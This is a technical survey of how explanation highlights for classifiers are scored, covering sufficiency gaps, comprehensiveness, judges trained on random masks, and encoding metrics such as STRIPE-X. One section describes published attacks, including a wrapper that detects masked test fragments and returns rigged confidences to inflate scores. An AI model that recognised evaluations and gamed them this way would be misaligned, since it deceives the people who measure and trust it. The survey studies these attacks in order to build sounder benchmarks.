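Masks drawn by flipping a fair coin almost never leave a small highlight. In a digit image of 784 pixels, a random mask keeps 392 on average, and nearly all masks keep between 350 and 434. The judge will practically never see fifty or fewer pixels during training. Short texts are less of a problem. The invented review with the two superb leads has 18 words, and its ten-word highlight is about the size of a typical mask. But a highlight of one or two words would come up about once in 1,500 masks.

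The choice of mask distribution matters in practice because a network learns best from cases that appear often in training. In theory, the ideal judge is the same for any distribution that gives every subset of features some chance of appearing. But if a highlight is much smaller than the training masks, it is again an out-of-distribution input, which is the problem random masking was supposed to solve.

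Even a perfect judge would be close to guessing from L2X's single background pixel, because that pixel contains almost no information about the digit. The doubt is about small highlights that do contain evidence. A judge that hasn't learned to use them will score them low, and the tester may conclude that a sufficient highlight is insufficient.

Judges can also err in the other direction. In the 2023 comparison, Jethani and colleagues used one judge for each dataset at every highlight size, from nothing to the whole input. They proved that, under a perfect judge, highlights from a selector without access to the true label can't on average beat the full input. Two such selectors did slightly beat it, one on retinal photographs and one on discharge notes. The excess roughly measures the judge's error, and they suggest that the judge may have learned smaller subsets better than larger ones.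 They also confirmed that the judge did as well as the original classifier on complete inputs. This basic check is worth copying, but it doesn't measure how well the judge handles small highlights.

The obvious remedy is to train on more small masks. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, did this for a different purpose. FastSHAP quickly estimates Shapley values, which measure how much each feature contributes on average when added to different subsets of the others. It needs a network that can handle masked inputs, and for training that network they replaced the coin tosses with the *Shapley kernel*. With d features, this distribution makes the chance of keeping exactly k of them proportional to

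1 / (k(d − k))

so very small and very large subsets are the most common sizes. For the 18-word review, one-word and two-word masks would make up about 24% of the training masks instead of 0.07%.

To score selectors, however, they trained a separate judge on random subsets of the features, with all subsets equally likely, which is the same as tossing a fair coin for each feature. Their selectors divided each image into 196 blocks. If the masks hid whole blocks, nearly all of them kept between 39% and 61% of the image. The scores covered highlights of every size from 0 to 100% of the image, so the judge had little training on inputs as small or as large as the extremes.

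*A dynamic risk score for early prediction of cardiogenic shock* (2023) describes a model that predicts when a patient's heart will stop pumping enough blood. To find out which of its 70 features mattered most, the researchers trained a second network with each feature randomly hidden half the time, then ran FastSHAP on it. During training, the second network usually received about 35 features, give or take four. This makes it reasonable for ranking features across many patients, but weak for testing whether two or three measurements are sufficient by themselves.

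Testers who expect highlights to cover 5% of the input should include training masks that keep about 5%. They can first choose at random how much of the input to keep, then choose which features to keep at random. Neither choice depends on the input, so this still protects against encoding. The masked copies that Hase and colleagues used for training varied similarly in how much of the input they kept.

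Another way to estimate the same probabilities is with a generative model, which fills in the hidden features with values that fit the visible ones. Puli and colleagues recommend using this method, a judge trained on random masks, or a combination of the two, whichever gives the highest probability to the true labels of randomly masked inputs held back from training. It would make sense to run that comparison on subsets of features as small as the highlights being tested.

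### A passing score can still hide the deciding feature

Even a perfect judge can give a good score to a highlight that leaves out something important. Puli and colleagues show this with three coin tosses, a, b and c. The label matches a 90% of the time when c is heads, and b 90% of the time when c is tails. A selector limited to showing one coin uses c to determine whether a or b matters, shows that coin, and leaves out c, just as the selector in the medical example left out the troponin result.

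The judge can't determine from a alone whether a matters, so its confidence that the label matches a is 0.7, halfway between 0.9 (when a matters) and 0.5 (when it doesn't). But the selector shows a only when a matters, so the judge's prediction is right 90% of the time. No highlight of any size could give higher accuracy, so accuracy alone can't reveal that c is missing from the highlight.

The encoding does show up in the average logarithm of the judge's confidence in the true label, where scores closer to zero are better. This selector scores about −0.44, compared with −0.33 for one that shows c together with the coin that matters. Testers should report this log score as well as accuracy. Puli and colleagues prove that a selector with the best possible log score can't be encoding.

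The proof doesn't help much when the highlight's size is tightly limited, because the best possible score may then be unattainable. A selector that always shows c encodes nothing, but its log score is only −0.69 because c alone gives no information about the label. The selector that conceals c scores better, so under a one-coin limit the test ranks a selector that encodes above one that doesn't.

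REAL-X made the same mistake. Puli and colleagues tested it on images made of four patches, two coloured and two containing pictures of cats or dogs. The colour determined which animal picture set the label. When REAL-X could select only one patch, it always selected the relevant animal and left out the colour. Its predictor was never trained on its selections, so training couldn't have produced a code between the selector and the predictor. Leaving out the colour was just the best option when only one patch was allowed. REAL-X is therefore protected against arbitrary signals such as "left means dog", but not against every form of encoding.

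Random masks also don't stop a selector from picking one-sided evidence. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath imagine a discharge note that says a patient "denies chest pain". Based on the full note, the patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital, but without the word "denies" the chance appears to be 80%. If the selector has access to the label showing that this patient did return, it can improve its score by dropping the word. They call this *label leakage*. It can make a highlight appear more predictive than the whole input, so a selector should never have access to the true labels of the inputs used to test it.

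### Testing the explained model instead of the label

Training the judge on true labels suits L2X and REAL-X as Jethani and colleagues used them, because the selector and predictor together make up the classifier. It can mislead when the selector is explaining a classifier that already exists. Suppose a film-review classifier wrongly treats the word "sequel" as a sign of a bad review, although reviews of sequels are evenly split between good and bad. A selector that highlights "sequel" correctly explains the classifier's prediction. But a judge trained on true labels will give good and bad roughly equal probability when it sees only that word, so the explanation will fail the test.

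To test the explained model, the tester can train the judge on that model's outputs. Puli and colleagues describe doing this by keeping the inputs and replacing the true labels with labels drawn from the model. In the FastSHAP study, Jethani and colleagues similarly trained a judge that saw only part of each input to match the explained model's probabilities on the full input. An optimal judge of this kind outputs the explained model's average confidence over all inputs that share the visible values. The tester can then compute the sufficiency gap from the judge's confidence.

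They used this judge to compare eight selectors on two sets of photographs. For each selector, they revealed the most important blocks first and measured how often the judge gave the same label as the explained model. KernelSHAP, a slower way of estimating Shapley values, scored 0.78 on one set when it hid blocks by setting them to zero. When it used a network trained on masked inputs instead, it scored 0.86, the best result on that set. Part of the improvement may come from better explanations, but the selector also used a network much like the judge, as REAL-X had.

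A judge that copies the explained model still doesn't show how that model works. For example, the classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them usually answers "husky" when there is a husky in the picture, because most photographs of huskies contain snow. The judge learns this pattern, so it will predict "husky" with high confidence when it sees the dog with the background hidden. The dog will then pass as a sufficient reason even though the classifier ignores it. Jethani and colleagues accept this consequence. Their judge measures dependence on the information a feature provides, even if the model's calculation doesn't use that feature. To find out whether the classifier uses the dog or the snow, a tester can run the classifier itself on photographs of huskies on grass.

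## Testing necessity and reading the two scores together

To test whether a highlight is necessary, a tester removes it and runs the judge again. The resulting fall in confidence, called comprehensiveness, was 0.57 for the film review in the first section. But a correct highlight can score close to zero.

### When either clue is enough

In the review that calls a film both "superb" and "brilliant", either word is enough for a positive label. With invented numbers, the classifier's confidence might be 0.95 on the whole review, 0.94 with either word removed, 0.93 on either word by itself, and 0.50 with both removed. If the selector highlights "superb", the sufficiency gap is 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02, which is excellent. But comprehensiveness is only 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01, because "brilliant" is still in the text. Highlighting "brilliant" instead gives the same two scores. Only highlighting both words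 raises comprehensiveness to 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45.

Carton and colleagues found a Wikipedia comment with two insults, only one of which the annotators had marked. The classifier lost no confidence when it saw the marked insult alone, and removing that insult lowered its confidence by just 0.001.

Redundancy of this kind is common in photographs. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) divides each image into a 7×7 grid and searches for the smallest sets of patches that preserve the network's confidence. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes such a search on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, requiring each set to keep at least 90% of the confidence on the full image. About 30% of the photographs had more than one such set, even though the sets could share no more than one patch. The search may have missed some sets because it extends only the most promising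 candidates at each step. In photographs with more than one set, a highlight can be sufficient and still look unnecessary.

One remedy is to train the selector to collect every clue. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) makes the necessity test part of the training objective. A single network labels a text and highlights parts of it, then receives the highlight and the complement as two new inputs. Training penalises the highlighting if the network no longer predicts the label from the highlight, or if it still predicts the label from the complement with confidence above a set limit. Highlighting only "superb" would incur the second penalty until the network also highlighted "brilliant". The labelling part learns only from complete texts, so it never adapts to the highlights.

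### When both clues are needed

Suppose a bank's model refuses loans only to applicants with both a low income and missed payments. Its confidence in "refuse" is 0.95 on the full application but 0.10 when given only one of the two facts (these numbers are also invented). Highlighting income alone gives a comprehensiveness of 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, so income is clearly necessary. The sufficiency gap is also 0.85, so income is far from sufficient. Adding the missed payments to the highlight closes the gap.

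*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) treats this case differently, using definitions from the theory of causation. A feature's necessity is the probability that, among cases with both the feature and the label, removing the feature would remove the label. Its sufficiency is the probability that, among cases with neither, adding the feature would produce the label. Measuring the sufficiency of low income means taking accepted applicants with higher incomes, lowering their incomes, and counting the refusals. The result depends on how many of those applicants have missed payments, whereas the sufficiency gap depends on what the judge does when the rest of one application is blank.

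Highlights that are sufficient and highlights that are necessary usually overlap. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) proves this under the condition that a sufficient set of features stays sufficient when more of the input is added. A set is sufficient if the output on that set is within ε of the output on the full input, and necessary if removing it brings the output within ε of the output on a blank input. Here ε is less than half the distance between the full and blank outputs. If a sufficient set and a necessary set had no features in common, removing the necessary set would leave the sufficient set intact. The resulting output would have to be within ε of both the full and blank outputs, which is impossible because they are more than 2ε apart.

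For the review with two words of praise, the output is 0.95 for the full input and about 0.50 for the blank one, so the result holds for any ε below 0.225. "Superb" alone is a sufficient set and the two words together are a necessary set, so both sets contain "superb".

The condition can fail in practice. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) gives an example in which a network labels part of a photograph "ladybug", but changes the label to a young newt when 20 more pixels from the same photograph are added. This kind of instability is worth checking for if a tester finds a sufficient highlight and a necessary highlight that don't overlap.

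### The four combinations

| Sufficiency gap | Comprehensiveness | Likely meaning | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | High | The highlight contains most of the evidence the judge uses | Shorten it to see whether it includes padding |
| Small | Low | Other evidence for the label remains in the complement, or the judge gives this label by default | Try a blank input, then search the complement for another sufficient highlight |
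| Large | High | The highlight is one part of a combination, or the judge handles fragments badly | Add back other parts until the gap closes, and try a second fill |
| Large | Low | The highlight is irrelevant or incomplete, or many weak clues support the label | Compare it with random highlights of the same length |

The blank input should be tested first, to rule out a default label like "no attack" in the first section. Carton and colleagues correct both sufficiency and comprehensiveness for this. They divide comprehensiveness by the fall in confidence from the full input to the blank one. For the review with two words of praise, the corrected comprehensiveness of "superb" is 0.01/0.45, or about 0.02, so a default label can't explain the low value. For the original film review, the corrected score is 0.57/0.42, or about 1.36, which they would cap at 1. It exceeds 1 because the remaining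 text is a complaint, which makes "positive" less likely than the blank input does.

The next step is to look for a second highlight. *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (2025) finds several non-overlapping highlights, one after another. In one photograph labelled "boat", it found five, covering parts of the boat, the water and the sky. A tester who stopped at the first would not have learned that the network also associates boats with their surroundings. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) looks for as many sets of image regions as possible, where each set keeps 90% of the original score when everything else is blurred. It accepts a set only if no smaller part of it would also keep 90%.

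A large sufficiency gap with low comprehensiveness doesn't prove that the highlight is irrelevant. In one of Carton and colleagues' examples, the task was to check the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The annotators' highlight was insufficient because it left out the album's title. Its sufficiency gap was 0.995 and its comprehensiveness was 0.224.

Low comprehensiveness can also reflect the type of model. Carton and colleagues scored the same human highlights with several classifiers. Average comprehensiveness was between 0.3 and 0.5 with RoBERTa, a language model, but very low with simpler classifiers such as logistic regression. The simpler models may rely on many words at once, so removing a few has little effect.

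Carton and colleagues also examine the contents of a highlight by randomly moving a growing share of its words into the complement and plotting both scores. Padding makes both scores worsen slowly. If the highlight contains several interchangeable clues, it stays sufficient for longer, but comprehensiveness falls quickly because the complement soon receives a clue that works by itself. If the clues work only in combination, sufficiency worsens quickly and comprehensiveness falls slowly.

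Human highlights in film reviews and personal attacks showed the pattern for interchangeable clues, while highlights for sentence pairs and for questions about several sentences showed the pattern for combinations. On the fact-checking dataset FEVER, both scores worsened quickly. Carton and colleagues interpret this as a sign of irrelevant words, though by their own scheme it should indicate a compact highlight. These curves can detect spare clues inside the highlight, but finding one outside it still requires a search.

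### Controlling for length

Both scores tend to improve as the highlight gets longer. A selector that highlights the whole input has a sufficiency gap of zero and leaves the judge with no text in the necessity test. A selector that marks half of every review will therefore usually score better than one that marks a tenth, even if it ranks the words less well.

The simplest control is to have every selector highlight the same number of features and to include random highlights of that size. In *c-Eval*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) keep the highlight fixed and measure the smallest change to the rest of the image that alters the label. A larger change means a better highlight. Adding useless pixels to the highlight can only raise this score, because it leaves fewer pixels to change. They therefore compare highlights of similar size, usually 10% of the features. For a photograph of a Bernese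 mountain dog, a LIME highlight scored 0.6297 and a plain square of the same size in the centre of the image scored 0.6154. The LIME highlight was therefore only slightly better than one that used no information about the model.

Some of the ERASER results also look different when compared with random highlights. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues found an average sufficiency gap of 0.330 for random rankings, so the gaps of less than 0.1 for LIME and attention were real improvements. On e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, attention had a gap of 0.583, compared with 0.487 for random rankings. Attention was therefore worse than chance at finding sufficient words, though slightly better than chance on comprehensiveness.

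A fixed length budget can be too large for an input with one decisive word and too small for one with evidence in ten places. ERASER and Hase et al. instead average the scores over several lengths. Reporting the whole curve alongside the average is better, because one selector may be best at 5% of the input and another at 50%.

### A score with a penalty for size

Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, combine sufficiency, necessity and size in a single score. Their Minimality-Sufficiency Integration, or MSI, is for selectors that give each pixel an importance between 0 and 1. The tester chooses a cutoff, and the pixels above it form the highlight. The score is

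MSI = ½ [(A − B) + (C − D)] − S

- A is the classifier's accuracy on the highlight alone.
- B is its accuracy on the complement.
- C is its average accuracy as the tester gradually reveals the highlight, starting with the most important pixels.
- D is its average accuracy as the tester starts with the highlight alone and gradually removes its most important pixels.
- S is the share of the image that the highlight covers.

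The first difference is large when the highlight is both sufficient and necessary. The second is larger when a selector ranks the strongest evidence first. Singh and colleagues use accuracy by default, but a tester can use confidence instead.

They illustrate the penalty with two highlights for the same handwritten digit, one covering 25% of the image and the other 89%. A standard deletion test gave both the same score, 0.118. Their MSI scores were also nearly equal before the penalty, at 0.864 for the small highlight and 0.868 for the large one. Subtracting the fraction of the image each highlight covers lowered the scores to 0.617 for the small one and −0.019 for the large one.

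MSI also deals with part of the redundancy problem. The measurement of D starts with the complement already hidden, so a second clue outside the highlight can't keep D high, but it still raises B. Suppose a highlight covers 20% of an image and another sufficient clue lies outside it, with A = 1, B = 1, C = 0.9 and D = 0.3 (invented numbers). MSI is ½(0 + 0.6) − 0.2 = 0.1. A bloated highlight that covers 65% of the image and leaves no clue outside, with B = 0.1 and the other accuracies unchanged, also scores ½(0.9 + 0.6) − 0.65 = 0.1. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a score near zero can mean either a redundant clue or a bloated highlight, so testers should report the parts of the formula as well as the total.

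Singh and colleagues also trained a selector, LAX, to find small highlights that preserve the label. On digits against cluttered backgrounds, LAX scored 0.582 and the best of five existing methods scored 0.128. Some advantage was likely because LAX's training goal resembles the score. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, LAX scored 0.007 and the next best method scored −0.206. But before the size penalty, the older method Grad-CAM scored 0.374 and LAX scored 0.345, so LAX's lead over Grad-CAM came from its smaller highlights. Another weakness is that the cutoff applies to importance values rather than ranks, so stretching or squeezing a selector's values can change its MSI without changing the order of the pixels.

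### Highlights in cancer reports

*Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025) shows how redundancy can affect training as well as testing. The study used 128,649 pathology reports to train and test models that identify which of 69 sites in the body a cancer began in. Specialists had highlighted the evidence in many of the reports, about 14 words at a time, or 4% of the text. Metzner and colleagues trained separate models on the highlights, the complements and the full reports, then tested all of them on 22,012 full reports. They did this with a standard language model for medical text and with a version that had an extra attention mechanism. Macro-F1 in the table averages over the cancer sites, giving rare sites as much weight as common ones.

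| Training text | Standard model: accuracy | Standard model: macro-F1 | Extended model: accuracy | Extended model: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 80.1% | 0.437 | 78.0% | 0.426 |
| Complements | 88.1% | 0.553 | 90.0% | 0.579 |
| Full reports | 88.5% | 0.567 | 90.0% | 0.597 |

Removing the specialists' evidence from the training text hardly affected accuracy. Metzner and colleagues had treated every exact repeat of a highlighted phrase as part of the highlight, so the models must have learned from other parts of the reports. Some of those parts could restate the diagnosis in different words, and some could contain accidental patterns. The larger fall in macro-F1 suggests that the highlights mattered more for rare cancers.

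The low accuracy of the models trained on highlights is harder to interpret. They learned from passages of about 14 words and then classified reports of about 550 words. Some of their errors may come from this mismatch rather than from a lack of evidence in the highlights. The highlights may also come from unusually difficult reports, because specialists added them when they disagreed with an automatic system's first choice of diagnosis.

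Metzner and colleagues also found that highlights for common cancers were more sufficient but less comprehensive than those for rare ones. They doubt that the specialists highlighted common cancers differently, and think it more likely that the models were more confident about labels with many training examples. Breast cancer accounted for 25,160 of the 87,252 training reports, and gallbladder cancer for 146. A model that tends to predict "breast" when evidence is scarce will keep that label on both the highlight and the complement, which raises sufficiency and lowers comprehensiveness. The correction for a blank input would help to test this explanation.

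They then used sufficiency to select highlights as extra training examples. With the standard model, adding all 96,679 highlights to the full reports raised accuracy from 88.5% to 88.8%. Keeping only the more sufficient ones gave 89.0% with a lenient threshold and 88.8% with a strict one. Adding the same number of new reports instead gave 90.3%.

### Does a small gap mean an informative highlight?

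In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (November 2025), Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens tested more directly whether sufficiency measures how informative a highlight is. They used four language models of similar size and human highlights from six text datasets. They reasoned that if a small gap means that a highlight is informative, a model should identify the highlighted words more easily and benefit more from learning about them. They tested the first prediction by training models to mark the highlighted words, and the second by training classifiers with a penalty for paying attention to other words.

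Neither prediction held. The average gap on a dataset was unrelated to how well models identified the highlighted words. With BERT, datasets with smaller gaps tended to benefit more from the attention penalty, but the correlation of −0.49 came from only six data points and was not significant (p = 0.33). The other three models showed a weak relationship or none.

For individual texts, the relationship was often reversed. Kamp and colleagues compared the 10% of texts with the largest gaps to the 10% with the smallest. On the dataset where the penalty had helped each model most, the classifier trained with the penalty was more accurate on the large-gap texts, by 62 percentage points for BERT and 75 for GPT-Neo, but only 9 for Pythia and 1 for ModernBERT.

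Part of this reversal probably comes from the formula. Kamp and colleagues measure confidence in the true label, not in the label the model chose. If a model with two labels misclassifies a text, its confidence in the true label is below 0.5, so the gap must also be below 0.5. Larger gaps can therefore occur only with correct predictions, even if the highlights are equally informative for correct and incorrect ones.

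Kamp and colleagues conclude that the gap measures how much the surrounding text changes the prediction, and propose calling it *contextual impact*. In one film review, a model was more confident in "positive" when it saw only "the greatest family-oriented" than when it saw the full text. The gap was negative because the other words lowered the model's confidence in that label. A gap near zero means the surrounding text makes little overall difference, either because it contains no evidence or because its evidence for and against the label cancels out. This interpretation supports using the gap to test whether a highlight can stand in for the full input, but not to rank highlights by how much evidence they contain.

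Length also matters in Kamp and colleagues' comparison of annotators. For a hate-speech dataset, they combined several people's highlights either by keeping every word anyone had marked or by keeping only the words everyone had marked. The first method gave smaller gaps with all four models, and the models mostly learned more from those highlights. They take this as a reason to include words that annotators disagree about. But the first method also produces longer highlights, so a comparison at equal length would be needed to separate the value of the disputed words from the effect of showing the judge more text.

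## How a highlight can pass the test without explaining anything

A highlight with good sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores should contain most of the evidence the judge uses. Hsia and colleagues tried to get such scores without improving any explanation. They first attacked the setup used in ERASER, where the explained model is also the judge, and then the one used in EVAL-X, where a separate judge is trained on randomly masked inputs. Both attacks worked, but they exposed different weaknesses.

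### A classifier that recognises the test

Masked text is easy to tell from normal text. In one of their examples, a selector takes "like acting is great" from a short film review and leaves "I this movie. The". A program that recognises such fragments can treat them differently from real reviews, and its users won't notice because they only submit real reviews. Hsia and colleagues built one around an ordinary classifier:

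1. Take every training text in three versions: complete, highlight only, and complement only. Record the label the classifier gave to the complete text.
2. Train a second network to recognise which version it has received and, for fragments, which label they belong to. With two labels there are five cases.
3. If the text is complete, return the classifier's normal output.
4. If it is a highlight for some label, return 100% confidence in that label.
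5. If it is a complement for some label, return 0% confidence in that label.

On film reviews, each selector highlighted 10% of the words. This wrapper did not change the classifier's accuracy or the highlights for complete reviews, but it changed the scores a great deal.

| Selector | Comprehensiveness, before | With wrapper | Sufficiency gap, before | With wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
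| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

With the wrapper, random words beat every honest selector on both scores.

Sufficiency improved less because it had less room to improve. Hsia and colleagues report that the original classifier's confidence already averaged 85.8% on the highlights, but it also averaged 77.7% on the complements, where the ideal is zero. The wrapper identified the version correctly for between 85% and 94% of the film texts, depending on the selector. On two other datasets it sometimes mistook a normal text for a fragment, which lowered the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by up to 1.5 points.

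To see how close these results are to the maximum, subtract the sufficiency gap from comprehensiveness. The confidence on the full input cancels out:

[p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x∖h)] − [p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | h)] = p(ŷ | h) − p(ŷ | x∖h)

The right-hand side is a difference between two probabilities, so it can't exceed 1. In the short review, the classifier's confidence in "positive" is 0.7 on the full text, 0.8 on the highlight and 0.4 on the complement. Comprehensiveness is 0.3 and the gap is −0.1, so the total is 0.4. A perfect wrapper raises the confidence on the highlight to 1 and lowers it on the complement to 0. The total is then 1, with 0.7 from comprehensiveness and 0.3 from sufficiency. A more confident classifier would shift the split towards comprehensiveness without changing the total. On film reviews, the wrapper raised the average total from 0.14 to 0.78. On the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ,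 LIME with the wrapper reached 1.00.

Probably nobody would deploy such a wrapper, but it is an extreme case of a problem that can also affect ordinary classifiers. Training on complete texts doesn't determine a classifier's output on fragments, so two classifiers that agree on every real review can get very different scores. The attack requires control over the classifier, so a tester who compares several selectors on one fixed classifier is safe from it. A tester who trains a separate judge to copy the classifier's outputs on complete inputs is also safe, because the wrapper doesn't change those outputs.

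Hsia and colleagues argue that optimising a benchmark's score is legitimate because benchmarks are supposed to inspire such efforts, and that a benchmark has failed if those efforts produce no better explanations. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) turns a similar idea into a definition for written explanations. A metric is "α-gameable" on a dataset if some model can score α, even with unlimited data, while its mentions of changes to the input are statistically unrelated to whether those changes affected its prediction. One existing test changes the input and, whenever a change affects the prediction, checks whether the explanation mentions it. A model that always mentions everything scores a perfect 1, so the test is 1-gameable on every dataset.

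### Words chosen to fit a label already decided

The wrapper has no effect on a judge that someone else trained, so against EVAL-X, Hsia and colleagues changed the highlights instead. In their system, an ordinary classifier first assigns a label based on the whole review. For each word in the review, the system then divides how often the word appears in training reviews with that label by how often it appears in the others, and highlights the words with the highest ratios. If the label is "positive", the highlight contains the review's most typically positive words. A fixed code book converts the highlight back into the label, so the system appears to select its evidence first and then classify from it.

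They also tried choosing words by testing them on the judge. With direct access, the system can try single words until the judge predicts the desired label, so one word is enough for the judge's accuracy to match the classifier's. Without access, they trained four stand-in judges with the same training procedure and used their majority vote.

| Words highlighted | Judge's accuracy, words typical of the label | Judge's accuracy, words chosen with stand-ins |
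|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% | 84.0% |
| 10 | 83.7% | 80.0% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 83.0% |
| 100 | 92.4% | 91.0% |

The classifier's own accuracy was 92.5%, except with one word chosen by the stand-ins, where it was 89.0%. Ten typical words narrowly pass by Hsia and colleagues' 10% threshold. The 83.7% for ten words is an average over five judges with a spread of 5.4 points, so the words would have failed the test with some of those judges. Twenty words pass more safely, at 89.4% with a spread of 2.6 points.

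### Did the judge make a mistake?

The best defence of the judge is that words like "superb" and "brilliant" are evidence for a positive label. EVAL-X is meant to catch highlights whose content doesn't predict the label, such as a full stop or a background pixel, so the judge was right to pass ten words of praise.

A highlight can pass the test without showing how the system reached its decision, because the system decides before it chooses which words to highlight. Suppose the classifier uses only the rating at the end of each review, such as "8/10". The system could highlight "superb", and the judge would predict a positive review from that word. That result can't show that the classifier ignores "superb", because the judge learned only from the true labels.

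The argument for using the judge is also weaker for mixed reviews. If a review contains both "superb" and "dreadful", the system can show the judge whichever word matches the classifier's decision. The judge receives only that word and predicts the same label. Its accuracy then partly measures how well the hidden classifier identifies the review's overall sentiment.

The attacks that consult the judge are more damaging because they can use the judge's errors and don't need real evidence. Puli and colleagues give an extreme example with four features, where the label depends on the second and third and the other two are noise. Suppose the judge has wrongly learned to answer "1" whenever it sees the first feature alone and "0" whenever it sees the fourth alone, with full confidence each time. A selector that knows the label can then get a perfect score by showing only noise, with the first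 feature for every 1 and the fourth for every 0.

The choice of score may be part of the trouble in the experiments. Hsia and colleagues reported accuracy and AUROC, which measures how well the judge's confidence ranks positive reviews above negative ones. Neither requires the judge to be confident. If "the" raises the judge's probability of "positive" from 50% to 51% on a positive review, the answer counts as correct. Its log score would be about −0.67, hardly better than the −0.69 for guessing, so reporting it would make this attack harder. The log score wouldn't help if the judge were confidently wrong.

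Puli and colleagues proved that the best possible log score rules out encoding, partly in response to this attack. But the proof assumes an ideal judge and no limit on highlight length, while the experiments used real judges and short highlights.

### Highlights that argue for one class

A selector can favour a label even if nobody designed it to. LIME, SHAP (a family of methods for estimating Shapley values) and Grad-CAM all explain one class at a time, and the user has to choose the class. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani and colleagues gave seven such methods the true label on three clinical datasets. On all three, the judge did better with the subsets of features that many of the methods selected than with the complete input, which the researchers interpret mainly as label leakage. Errors in the judge could also produce this improvement, but with two selectors that provably can't leak on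 average, the improvement was much smaller.

Naming the predicted class instead of the true one stops the highlight from doing better than the full input on average, but the highlight can still make the prediction look too certain for a particular patient. Jethani and colleagues imagine a model that gives a patient a 52% chance of dying, and a doctor who has time to read only the highlighted parts of the notes. If the highlights support the prediction of death, the doctor may miss findings that point the other way, including some that should affect treatment.

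This kind of one-sidedness improves a highlight's score on the sufficiency gap. In the discharge note example, the patient's predicted chance of returning to hospital is 55%, or 80% without the word "denies". The one-sided highlight, which leaves out "denies", has a gap of 0.55 − 0.80 = −0.25. A balanced highlight that gives 57% (an invented number) has a gap of −0.02. Smaller gaps count as better, so the misleading highlight gets the better score. Carton and colleagues' version, which treats negative gaps as zero, gives both a perfect score.

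Jethani and colleagues recommend selectors that keep the probabilities of all the labels close to their values on the full input. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(y | x) × log [p(y | x) / p(y | h)]

The sum runs over the possible labels y, and D is zero only if the highlight gives exactly the same probabilities as the full input. For the discharge note, D is about 0.16 for the one-sided highlight and less than 0.001 for the balanced one, so the balanced highlight now correctly ranks above the one-sided one. A tester can report D next to the sufficiency gap without running the judge again, because both use the same outputs.

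In practice the advantage was modest. When the other methods explained the predicted class, a selector based on D clearly came first on photographs of the retina. On heart recordings, REAL-X, which also tries to preserve the probabilities, was almost level with Grad-CAM. On discharge notes, LIME and a version of SHAP were slightly ahead. Jethani and colleagues point out that none of these selectors directly optimises the score used in the comparison. They also defend explaining a single class if it is the same for every input, for example to find which parts of a molecule help stop a bacterium growing.

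### A definition of encoding

Hsia and colleagues define encoding by how someone made the highlight. If the only thing taken from the classifier was its predicted label, the highlight encodes that label. Puli and colleagues define it by what the highlight conveys. Let v be a set of features, a the values they take, and E a variable that equals 1 if the selector chose exactly that set. A selector encodes if, for some highlights that it really produces,

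p(y | x_v = a, E = 1) ≠ p(y | x_v = a)

A selector encodes when learning that it chose certain features changes the probability of the label, even for someone who already knows those features' values. For this to happen, the values must leave some doubt about whether the selector would choose those features, and the choice must carry information about the label that the values don't. A selector that picks words by tossing a coin meets the first condition but not the second, so it doesn't encode.

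The two definitions can disagree about the same highlight. With one typical word, the judge was right 61.5% of the time and the system 92.5%, so most of the information lay in the choice of word. With 100 typical words, the judge's accuracy was within 0.1 points of the system's. Such a highlight still encodes by Hsia and colleagues' definition, but it may hardly encode by Puli and colleagues' definition, because the words themselves now carry almost all the information. Puli and colleagues' definition determines whether a reader can take the highlight at face value, but not whether the explained model used those words.

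Their definition covers three patterns. The simplest is a code based on position, like the dog and cat pixels described earlier. In the second, the selector makes a prediction and then selects text that sounds like it. From "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great", it infers that the film was bad and highlights "terrible", which describes the day. Choosing words typical of an already chosen label can produce this pattern. In the third, the selector leaves out a feature that determines which other features matter, like the troponin result in the chest-pain example.

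The third pattern can come from ordinary methods and needn't involve anything that looks like a code. Puli and colleagues construct a small classifier that predicts as well as possible but whose highest attention weight never falls on the deciding feature. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024), in *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, tested 12 common selectors on artificial data built from AND, OR and exclusive-or rules, where they could list every valid way to work out the label. They found that a selector's ranking of the inputs can itself carry information about the label. Encoding in this broad sense is therefore more a side effect than a deliberate deception.

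### Measuring it

The definition leads to a score called ENCODE-METER, which measures how much knowing E reduces uncertainty about the label, on average, once the highlighted values are known. This quantity is called conditional mutual information, and it is zero exactly when the selector doesn't encode. To estimate it, a tester trains a network to guess from the visible values whether the selector would have chosen them, sometimes with the label supplied and sometimes without. If the label improves the guesses, the choice and the label are linked even when the visible values are known.

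Puli and colleagues subtract a multiple of this quantity from the judge's log score:

STRIPE-X = log score − α × ENCODE-METER

In the three-coin example from the section on EVAL-X, one selector hides coin c, which determines whether a or b matters. If a is heads, the label is heads with probability 0.7. Anyone who knows that the selector chose a can infer that a matters, which raises the probability to 0.9. The uncertainty about the label, measured as entropy, is 0.611 without that knowledge and averages ½(0.325 + 0.693) = 0.509 with it, so ENCODE-METER is about 0.10. With α = 20, the value Puli and colleagues use, STRIPE-X is −0.44 − 20 × 0.10, or about −2.5. The selector that always shows c scores −0.69, so STRIPE-X ranks it higher, whereas EVAL-X ranked it lower.

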